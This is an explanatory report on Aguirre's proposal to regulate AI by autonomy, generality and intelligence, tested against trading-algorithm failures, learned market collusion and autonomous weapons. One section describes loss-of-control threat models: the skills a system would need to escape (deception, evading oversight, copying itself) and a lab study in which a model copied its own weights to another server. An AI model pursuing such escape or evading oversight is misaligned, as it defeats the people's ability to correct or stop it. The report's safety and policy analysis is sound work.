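# Risks and rules for AI systems strong on only two of autonomy, generality and intelligence

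## What are the three properties, and why might lacking one make a system safer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in what they do well, how many kinds of task they can take on, and how far they act without a person's involvement. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a chatbot and a driverless car can all do harm, but in different ways, and rules that suit one may be useless for another. Lawmakers who want to be strict only with dangerous systems need a way to identify them. Some proposals use a single number, such as the amount of computation used in training. Others use a capability profile, which rates a system on each of several properties.

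*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes profiling AI systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He wants governments to prevent the development of AI that is strong in all three properties. He reads AGI, which normally stands for "artificial general intelligence", as "autonomous general intelligence", so that each letter names a property. Under his proposal, a system that lacks one of the three would face lighter legal duties.

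Three kinds of system have exactly two of the properties. A narrow autonomous system, such as a trading agent or a driverless car, acts alone and performs well, but only in one domain. An oracle is a capable, general system that answers questions and takes no actions of its own. A weak general agent acts alone across many kinds of task but performs worse than a human expert.

### The definitions

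Under the definition in the essay's appendix, a system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Driverless cars, robots and financial trading bots meet this definition. Programs that label images and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, do not.

Aguirre defines autonomy in terms of supervision. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, traces much of the field's usage to an older textbook definition by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own perceptions and learning. A trading program that follows fixed rules with nobody watching is autonomous by Aguirre's definition but not by theirs. Aguirre's definition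 seems more useful for safety, because an unsupervised program's bad trade goes through before anyone can object, whether the program learned its rule or a programmer wrote it.

Generality is strong if a system has a wide scope, performs tasks for which its makers did not deliberately train it, and can learn new ones to a significant degree. GPT-4 qualifies because it was trained largely to predict text, which takes so many different skills to do well that the model picked up abilities nobody had aimed for. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, does not qualify, and neither do driverless cars or image generators. Generality matters for safety because it makes a system harder to predict. No human can foresee a strong chess program's moves, but the program will only ever play chess. Aguirre argues that with a general system, people cannot foresee even the range of things it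 will do.

Intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. A system counts as intelligent if it reaches human expert level on the tasks it does best. The standard is higher for a general system, which must reach that level across a broad range of tasks, than for a narrow one, which needs only one expert skill. AlphaFold meets the standard, and so does o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in late 2024. GPT-4 and Apple's voice assistant Siri do not.

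MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given the rules in advance, is hard to classify. The appendix lists it as both general and intelligent, which would group it with the oracles. But DeepMind trained it separately for each game, so the learning method was general while each trained player was narrow. A regulator would have to decide which of the two to classify.

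*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) classifies AI systems along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. It profiles DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools and Waymo's driverless cars. Like Aguirre's scheme, it includes autonomy and generality, but it has no separate dimension for intelligence and it separates efficacy from autonomy, which Aguirre combines. Aguirre's three properties are therefore not the only way to classify AI systems, and a system's power to affect the world may deserve separate attention.

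### Eight profiles

Each property can be strong or weak, which gives eight combinations.

| Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | A system with this profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | weak | weak | Siri, as of early 2025 |
| strong | weak | weak | A bot that bids in auctions |
| weak | strong | weak | GPT-4 without tools |
| weak | weak | strong | AlphaFold |
| strong | weak | strong | A driverless car that drives better than people (narrow autonomous system) |
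| weak | strong | strong | o3 without tools (oracle) |
| strong | strong | weak | AutoGPT (weak general agent) |
| strong | strong | strong | No AI system in March 2025; human experts |

Most of these placements follow from examples in the essay. The rows for o3 and AutoGPT are inferred from the essay's definitions, because Aguirre described those two kinds of system only in general terms, as a highly capable system that is "passive" and as a trustworthy but limited personal assistant. AutoGPT is an open-source program from 2023 that ran GPT-4 in a loop with tools and memory. Developers call this kind of software around a model a scaffold.

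The rows for narrow systems are still accurate since March 2025, except perhaps for Siri, but those for general systems are out of date. In early 2025 most people used general models to answer questions, so GPT-4 and o3 looked like natural examples of systems without autonomy. Developers have since built agents on the leading models, and whether a general model acts or only answers now depends largely on what someone connects it to. The newer general agents are also no longer weak in the way AutoGPT was. As of December 2026, the strongest match experts on many tasks and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. That puts them in or near the row that Aguirre left empty. How near depends on how broad a "broad range" of tasks has to be, which is a measurement problem.

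Even fairly recent assessments of this point may be out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that agents could not yet operate alone for long enough to escape human control. It also found that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the tasks would have become about 2.7 times as long in the ten months since.

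### The argument from the missing property

People stay in charge of most machines because the machines need someone to start them, handle what their designers did not foresee, and supply the skill they lack. To take over a person's role completely, or to escape human direction, a system would need three properties. It would need autonomy, the ability to act unaided, because otherwise people could stop it by declining to start it. It would need generality, the ability to handle whatever arises, because otherwise the first unfamiliar problem would bring a human back in. And it would need enough intelligence to do all this at least as well as people do, because otherwise an employer would keep the person and anyone trying to stop the system would outwit it. If each property is necessary, removing any one should prevent both outcomes.

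The argument covers two outcomes, replacement and escape, and the support for them differs. On replacement, Aguirre cites OpenAI's published definition of AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition includes all three properties, with "most economically valuable work" standing for generality. He also cites economic modelling by Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which wages rise up to a point as firms automate more of each job, then collapse once machines can do the whole job. That pattern would fit the idea that the last missing property makes the difference, but it comes from a model and has not yet been tested in a real labour market.

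To escape, a system would need to use several different skills together, in sequence, over long periods and outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists agentic planning, deception, insight into other people's beliefs, awareness of its own situation, evasion of oversight, persuasion, and the ability to copy itself and keep running. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server. But the models that evaluators had tested could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power, and that one missing skill was enough to stall the whole sequence.

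Competence matters for a similar reason. Aguirre notes that if a plan has 20 steps and each succeeds 97 per cent of the time, the whole plan works a little more than half the time. At 90 per cent per step, it works about 12 per cent of the time. A system that is modestly less competent at each step is therefore much less likely to complete a long task, at least if it cannot notice and repair its own mistakes.

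The idea that lacking one property makes a system safer predates Aguirre's essay. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the risk of losing control over the general systems of its day negligible, but warned that the risk might grow considerably if developers fully succeeded in building autonomous ones. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a similar view from the literature it surveys, that a system unable to carry out long-term plans is unlikely to accumulate power. Aguirre added the claim that a lack of generality or intelligence would protect people just as well as a lack of autonomy.

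That claim soon reached a wider audience through the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an April 2025 meeting, which reprinted Aguirre's diagram of three overlapping circles. The document described AlphaFold and a robotic lawn mower as easy to control. It also considered a harder case, a future driverless car that outperforms every human driver, and said the car would be autonomous and intelligent but would pose "a negligible loss-of-control risk due to low generality". It then proposed research on three kinds of system, each lacking one of the properties: minimally agentic systems, systems with a restricted domain, and systems with bounded competence. When the exchange met again in May 2026, its participants kept both the diagram and the example of the car.

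More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the 2025 meeting. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, of government AI institutes in Britain, Japan and Korea, and of universities such as Tsinghua, Berkeley and MIT, all in their individual capacities. Agreement on that scale carries some weight, but the *Singapore Consensus* offers no study to support the sentence about the car. It is mainly about general-purpose AI and mentions driverless cars only as an illustration. It is also not wholly independent of the essay, because Max Tegmark, who helped to plan the meeting and coordinate the writing, and two other contributors are among the people Aguirre thanks for comments. The passage is an endorsement that many experts had the chance to object to, which is weaker evidence than a test would be.

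There is also a question of what the sentence rules out. AI can do harm in at least three ways:

- An accident is harm that nobody intended, from a system that fails or that does the wrong thing while people can still correct it or switch it off.
- Misuse is harm that a person deliberately brings about with a system's help.
- Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop a system whose actions they do not want.

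The claim about the car concerns only the last of these, and a car can kill people without being out of control in that sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for scenarios with general-purpose systems in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Under that definition, a car with only narrow AI could not cause loss of control, so the claim would be true by definition. Under the broader wording in the list, the claim can be tested against evidence. For instance, a narrow system might act too fast for its supervisors to control it for a few minutes, and do its damage in that time.

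### Product or sum?

A small model makes the argument's assumptions explicit. Let *a*, *g* and *i* be a system's levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each between 0 and 1. The numbers below are illustrative, since there is no agreed way to measure these levels.

Suppose risk is the product *a* × *g* × *i*. A system at 0.9 on all three scores 0.73. The superhuman car, with 0.9 for autonomy and intelligence but 0.1 for generality, scores 0.08, a ninth as much. If risk is instead the sum of the three, divided by three to keep it between 0 and 1, the first system scores 0.90 and the car 0.63, so removing nearly all the generality cuts the risk by less than a third. Aguirre's case for lighter rules is therefore strong only if risk behaves more like the product than the sum.

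When risk is calculated as a product, a small rise in the lowest level can increase it sharply. If the car's generality went from 0.1 to 0.3, its risk would triple, whereas under the sum it would rise by about a tenth. So the formula that makes two-property systems look safe also makes their safety depend on the third property staying low. How easily someone can add that property is a separate question.

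Multiplying the three properties looks most plausible for loss of control, because the argument that it could happen depends on several conditions all being met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar argument with different factors. A system must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. If any of these conditions is absent, the scenario does not occur. This supports multiplying the factors more than it supports Aguirre's choice of them, because autonomy, generality and intelligence mostly describe the first condition. Two systems with identical profiles could carry very different risks if one answered customers' queries and the other had free access to a cloud computing platform.

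Some of the literature that seems to support multiplying the three properties to estimate risk is also consistent with adding them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), for example, holds that people's practical ability to monitor and correct agents shrinks as the agents become more capable and gain autonomy and access to tools. That is probably right, but risk rises with each property under both formulas. Distinguishing the two formulas would require cases in which two properties are high and the third is low.

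Neither formula describes accidents well. High autonomy makes them worse because nobody is there to catch the error. Low intelligence can also raise the risk, since an incompetent agent makes more mistakes than a skilled one. Generality has mixed effects. A driverless car counts as narrow, yet Aguirre remarks that it needs extensive knowledge of the world to become reliable enough for the road.

In cases of misuse, a person supplies whatever the system lacks. Somebody who wants to make a weapon already has goals and can act on them, including by carrying out many-step plans. That person may lack expertise, which a system can provide without taking any action itself. In terms of the model, the levels that count are those of the human and the machine together, so a low *a* in the machine offers little protection. Aguirre concedes this in a note, where he suggests that an expert virology system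 should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive, and so strong in only one property. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on states' duties to regulate AI, holds that disastrous outcomes do not require AGI.

The argument may have a gap even for loss of control, because people can hand over decisions without any system seizing them. If an oracle's advice is reliably better than its users' own judgement, they may come to approve whatever it recommends, and their formal power to refuse may no longer give them much control. The users would then carry out the actions, as in misuse, but nobody would intend harm. Aguirre himself objects to the word "advice" for what a far more capable system tells people to do.

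None of this contradicts the essay's position, which is more modest than the phrase "negligible risk" might suggest. Aguirre expects systems with two of the properties to need "major efforts to manage", and compares a tool with a chainsaw and full AGI with a pet tiger. Chainsaws injure people through clumsiness and malice, but they do not act on their own. The comparison implies that if the risk of losing control depends on the product of the three properties, narrow autonomous systems should have caused many accidents, some of them serious, but people should still have been able to stop the systems. If the risk is closer to the sum of the properties, there should be cases in which people could not stop a narrow system in time. Trading programs have acted faster than any supervisor can for many years, so their record is a good place to start looking.

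## What goes wrong when trading systems act alone, and what do the rules require?

Trading programs buy and sell without a person approving each order, and most can do nothing else. People have not always stopped them in time. In 2012 one faulty program cost a large US broker more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In 2010 programs reacting to one another helped crash the US stock market for a few minutes. Researchers have also found, mostly in simulations, that programs that learn from experience can end up trading like members of a cartel.

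### Speed: Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. One of its programs, an order router called SMARS, split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the router's failure in an enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

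The fault began with Power Peg, a function in SMARS that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 the firm installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

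On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending child orders long after the parent orders were complete. It generated 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The eventual loss averaged about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes.

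Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, had no automatic alarm and lagged when volume was high. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

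The router was strongly autonomous by Aguirre's definitions, since nobody supervised its individual orders, but it was neither general nor intelligent. Speed at a clerical task like splitting orders is not much of a cognitive skill, and this router could not distinguish finished orders from unfinished ones. A working router arguably meets the lower standard of intelligence for narrow systems, because it splits orders faster than any human expert, but this one is better classed as a one-property system. A law that imposed duties only on systems with two or three properties would not have covered it.

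The case also shows that the product formula describes accidents badly. Rated 0.9 for autonomy and 0.1 each for generality and intelligence, the router scores 0.009, about an eightieth of the score of a system at 0.9 on all three. The case is more mixed as evidence about loss of control. Nothing in the software prevented Knight's staff from disconnecting it at any moment, but they didn't know what to disconnect. Although the system was narrow, they could not stop it in time because it did its damage faster than they could diagnose the fault.

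### Interaction: the flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can cause trouble together even when none of them malfunctions. On 6 May 2010, markets were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) excerpts the official report, in which staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) put this sale at the centre of their account.

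The fund had set its program to sell contracts at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast that made it sell. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought some of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* calls this the "hot potato" effect. It raised trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, which gave the high-frequency traders more contracts to resell.

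A simplified model shows how this feedback could make a cautious-sounding rule aggressive. Let *V* be the number of contracts that would trade each minute without the program, and let each contract the program sells lead to *m* contracts of trading, including the sale itself. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, it will sell 0.09 × (*V* + *mS*) in the next. With *m* at 1, its sales settle at about 10 per cent of *V*. If each contract changes hands six times, they settle at about 20 per cent, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived. Once *m* exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, sales grow every minute until the program has nothing left to sell. In practice, *m* would vary from minute to minute.

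The program finished in about 20 minutes. From 2:41 to 2:44 the E-Mini fell by about 3 per cent, and traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption elsewhere. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) described widespread disruption "within minutes". The E-Mini stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and prices then began to recover.

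*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have developed, reports the finding that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it. The fund's sale may not have been the only trigger. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large deceptive sell orders in the same market that day.

The fund's program had only one of the three properties, autonomy. The high-frequency programs arguably had two, since they were also very good at predicting short-term price movements. Both kinds did roughly what their owners intended. A careful reviewer might have objected to a selling program that ignored prices, and the official lessons reprinted in *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) single out that weakness. But the size of the danger depended on how other firms' programs would react,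 which a capability profile cannot capture because it describes one system at a time.

### Learned collusion

Competing traders can sometimes earn more if they all trade less. Someone who knows that an asset is underpriced wants to buy a lot of it, but heavy buying pushes the price up. If two informed traders both buy modestly, the price moves less and both make more money. Each could earn even more by buying heavily while the other buys modestly, so a cartel normally lasts only if its members punish cheating. In human cartels, the members usually have to talk to one another to keep the arrangement going.

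In a 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that software can collude without communicating. In their simulation, sellers' programs repeatedly set prices, learned by trial and error, and settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price too for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

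*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) moved this kind of experiment to a financial market. In the baseline simulation, two programs trade a new short-lived asset in each period. Each program chooses one of 15 order sizes based on the last price, the last asset's value and what the current asset will be worth at the end of the period. The other participants are noise traders who buy and sell at random, investors who buy when the price looks low but ignore news about the asset, and a market maker who sets the price.

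The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *x*), of how much it will earn in the long run from order *x* in situation *s*. With 31 possible prices and 10 possible values, the table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries. After each trade the program updates one entry:

*Q*(*s*, *x*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *x*) + *α* [*π* + *ρ* max *Q*(*s*′, *x*′)]

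*π* is the profit from the trade, and the last term is the best estimate available in the next situation, *s*′. The baseline gives new experience a weight *α* of 0.01 and discounts the future by a factor *ρ* of 0.95. The programs choose mostly at random early on, then shift to almost always choosing the order with the highest estimate. Each experiment had 1,000 independent runs, each of which continued until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods.

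Dou and colleagues measured collusion on a scale from 0, where the programs earn what they would by competing, to 1, where they earn as much as a perfect cartel. In a market with little noise and many investors who ignore news, the programs averaged about 0.75. Their profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level, while a perfect cartel of two in this type of market would earn about 12.5 per cent above it. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

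There is good evidence that the threat of punishment in response to price changes sustained these profits. When the researchers disturbed the price slightly after training, the programs did not react. After larger disturbances, both traded aggressively, at a cost to themselves, and became restrained again about two periods later. In effect, an unusual price served as a sign of cheating. When the researchers retrained the programs without the last price as an input, the measure of collusion dropped to zero.

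In noisier markets the programs colluded through a learning error. Random orders from noise traders sometimes turned a large order into a large loss. The program then lowered its estimate for large orders and stopped placing them, so the estimate was never corrected. Lucky gains did not offset this, because the program repeated the lucky order until its estimate came back down. Both programs therefore drifted towards small orders, which a cartel would also have chosen. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively, it gained at the other's expense and the other did not respond. Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity", and it also appeared wherever few investors ignored news. By either route, greater collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate.

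Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper's abstract rules out. The objection has some force for the second route, in which no program enforces anything. It is weaker for the first, where the programs behave much like a cartel, even if "collusion" is the wrong word for it.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) introduces a test that separates the two. The test copies a simulated market while it is running, forces one trader to cheat in the copy, and compares how its rival behaves in the two versions. In the pricing game from the 2020 paper, Q-learning programs punished cheating. They answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the cheater lost money. In a trading market, Q-learning programs moved 86 per cent of the way from competitive to cartel-like trading, yet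 the rival never reacted and cheating was profitable. With less noise, the rival reacted weakly, but cheating was still profitable. The trading result is compatible with the earlier results because Tran and Yu's trading market has no investors who ignore news, and the theory of Dou and colleagues implies that punishment cannot sustain collusion without such investors.

More advanced learning programs can punish too. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained ten pairs of neural-network agents, each of which had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. The agents could observe past prices but not each other's trades. All ten pairs sold on better terms than competing agents would have. When the researchers forced one agent to make a different first trade that would otherwise have been profitable, the other sold faster over the next few steps and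 pushed the price down. The resulting loss outweighed the first agent's gain in all 10,000 paired tests. However, the market had almost no random noise, so price changes were an unusually clear sign of what the other agent had done.

Language models behaved differently when Tran and Yu gave thirteen of them a description of a market and an instruction to maximise profit, without mentioning competition or collusion. None of those that traded punished cheating, and they earned no more than competitors would. Some barely adjusted their orders to the size of the market, which made them appear to hold back like a cartel when trading was heavy. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, traded at close to the competitive level. Of nine models that set prices instead, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of its eight sessions. Many models wrote about price wars that they never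 started. The tests left out other developers' leading models and agents with extra tools, so they do not show that language models cannot collude.

All of these experiments used simulated markets, usually with only two learning traders. Real markets have more participants, and in the low-noise simulations of Dou and colleagues, collusion weakened as the number of learning programs rose from four to nine. Learning was also slow. The runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, and at one trade a second the shortest would last about 230 days without a break. Firms can avoid the wait by training their programs in simulation first, which Dou and colleagues note hedge funds often do. But each firm would then be training against its own guess at its rivals' programs, whereas the programs in these experiments learned alongside each other. These results do not show whether separately trained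 programs would still collude when they met.

The Q-learning traders were autonomous and narrow. When they learn to punish, they probably count as intelligent within their small market, since people find that hard to do without talking. Traders that collude by mistake hardly count as intelligent, but they harm other traders about as much. A language model that places its own orders is a general system with added autonomy. GPT-5.5 was one of the more capable models tested and also one of the more competitive, which is at least a reason not to assume that market harm rises with each of the three properties.

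### What the rules cover

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, addresses failures like Knight's. It requires brokers to block orders before they reach the exchange if they would breach a preset credit or capital limit, or if they look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

The rule was already in force when Knight's trading system failed. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The firm accumulated $6.65 billion of long and short positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, an automatic limit would have taken effect in about a second. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement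 action under the rule. The trading loss was much larger than the penalty and probably did more to persuade other brokers to comply.

European law covers more stages of a trading program's life. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, summarises the main technical standard, RTS 6. Firms must test their trading algorithms before using them, apply limits before each trade, monitor trading in real time and keep records. RTS 6 also requires alerts within five seconds of a problem and a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel all its outstanding orders. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in five seconds, which a firm of its size could have survived. But someone still has to decide to use the kill function, and the SEC found that Knight's technical staff lacked clear guidance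 on when to disconnect a faulty system.

These measures might not have prevented the flash crash. The fund meant to sell $4.1 billion of contracts, so a limit based on what it could afford might well have let the order through. Trading halts are better suited to failures caused by programs interacting, because they stop every program at once and nobody has to work out which is at fault. In the United States, share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, and again if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. Separate price bands can pause trading in a single share. Halts suit markets because most orders can wait a few minutes, but a driverless car cannot simply stop on a motorway.

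Exchanges could also slow trading down all the time by using frequent batch auctions, which collect the orders that arrive within a short interval and settle them together at one price. This would remove much of the reward for being a few microseconds faster, but prices would take longer to reflect news. Aldridge reports that when Taiwan switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020, liquidity improved for shares in small and medium-sized companies.

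Order limits and trading halts do not address learned collusion, which involves orders of ordinary size and no sudden fall in prices. Competition law is also hard to apply to it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and its European counterpart requires an agreement or concerted practice. Enforcers therefore look for communication or shared intent, and the programs in these experiments had neither. Lawmakers have reason to leave independent behaviour alone, since every firm has to take account of its rivals' prices and a court could hardly order it to ignore them.

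Some recent laws address part of the problem. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, targets pricing algorithms that several firms use and that draw on competitors' data. Two funds that each trained their own program would not be sharing such an algorithm. Financial supervisors have mostly extended existing duties. According to Ren and colleagues, a briefing from the European Securities and Markets Authority holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others and applies its expectations on governance and explanation to AI. In the United States, new guidance for banks on model risk replaced the older version in April 2026, but it excludes generative and agentic AI.

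That omission matters because the older rules assume that a firm can inspect a program's logic and that the program will behave the same way after approval. With a language-model agent, the firm may be unable to inspect the logic, and the agent's behaviour may change. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues review, 69 per cent of fake news items reached a trading agent's decision and 27 per cent changed the trade. An order limit would cap the loss from such a trade but could not detect that the news behind it was false.

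Regulators could instead define collusion by how programs behave, and test for it. The right remedy would depend on the cause. Koulouris and Campajola cite a training method that reduced collusion in simulations by penalising retaliation. Tran and Yu found that the learning bias disappears if a program also updates its estimates for orders it did not place. To choose between these remedies, a supervisor would need to experiment on the programs or copies of them, because it could not identify the cause from prices alone. Tran and Yu trained pairs of small language models that charged the same high prices and earned almost the same profits, but only some pairs punished a price cut.

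## What goes wrong with autonomous weapons and driverless cars, and what do the rules require?

Autonomous weapons and driverless cars act on the physical world without a person approving each move, and each does only one kind of job. The capable ones are therefore narrow autonomous systems, like the better trading programs. Their records are very different. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles killed three allied airmen within eleven days. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, although California barred the company's cars from freeways in November 2026.

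### From sensor to shot

Most autonomous weapons go through the same steps, and a person can intervene at each of them.

| Step | What the machine does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Waits for instructions | Set the area, time limit, target types and firing mode |
| Detection | Picks out an object by radar, camera or heat and follows it | Compare the object with other information, such as flight plans |
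| Classification | Matches the object's speed, course, shape or signals to stored descriptions of targets | Reject the label |
| Engagement | Aims and fires | Approve the shot, or veto it in time |
| Flight | Steers the munition to the target | Abort, if the weapon allows it and the radio link works |

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons mainly by whether an operator chooses the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. The directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank.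 A drone sent to destroy a particular column of tanks would therefore be semi-autonomous, but the same drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley would be autonomous.

Other definitions draw the line elsewhere or don't draw one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats autonomy as a spectrum based on how much control the operator has over identifying, tracking and engaging a target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter if one program found the targets and passed them to several missiles that aren't autonomous by themselves.

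### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, and in semi-automatic mode an operator approves each shot. Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004.

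Patriot's software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that label covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was coming for them, and fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

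On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. US Central Command investigated and found that Patriot units had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the electronic query system worked poorly, that batteries were often cut off from other sources of information, and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

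Those numbers make false alarms a serious problem even for very accurate software. Suppose the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the objects it identified as missiles would be friendly aircraft. Many batteries could see the same flight, so the true number of chances for error was much higher, in the millions by the task force's estimate.

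A person approved the shot at the Tornado, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved its crew. The operators had little information beyond the software's label and the missing reply, and no time to get more. The task force recommended giving operators more control, with new displays and training. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, was less hopeful in *Patriot Wars* (2017), because people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs intervention. Changes that give operators better information or more time, such as narrower criteria for a threat, would probably be more useful.

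### Libya and Ukraine

Weapons that search for and attack vehicles or people on the ground raise harder questions than Patriot, which defends against fast-moving machines, and it is often uncertain whether anyone has used them autonomously. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that retreating forces in Libya had been attacked the year before by drones and by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone. The panel described the weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The report did not establish that a Kargu-2 was in autonomous mode when it attacked, or that one killed anybody, though many news stories called this the first time a robot had killed on its own initiative. The manufacturer said the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button.

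In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target. An operator picks the target on a screen, and the software keeps following it if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the US directive, these drones are semi-autonomous. But in 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had made some attacks without human control, and in 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and choose its own targets. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, since a drone may look and fly the same whether a person or a program chose its target. Autonomous attacks in Ukraine are plausible and may be common, but the public evidence does not show how often they happen or how many of the dead were civilians.

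### Escalation and responsibility

When opposing forces both use autonomous weapons, each side's system reacts to the other's, much as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010. Suppose each system fires 1.2 shots for every incoming shot. Fire then grows by 44 per cent each time both sides respond, and after ten such cycles one stray shot has become 38. Ammunition and distance would limit this in practice, but no one can pause both armies the way a stock exchange can pause all trading.

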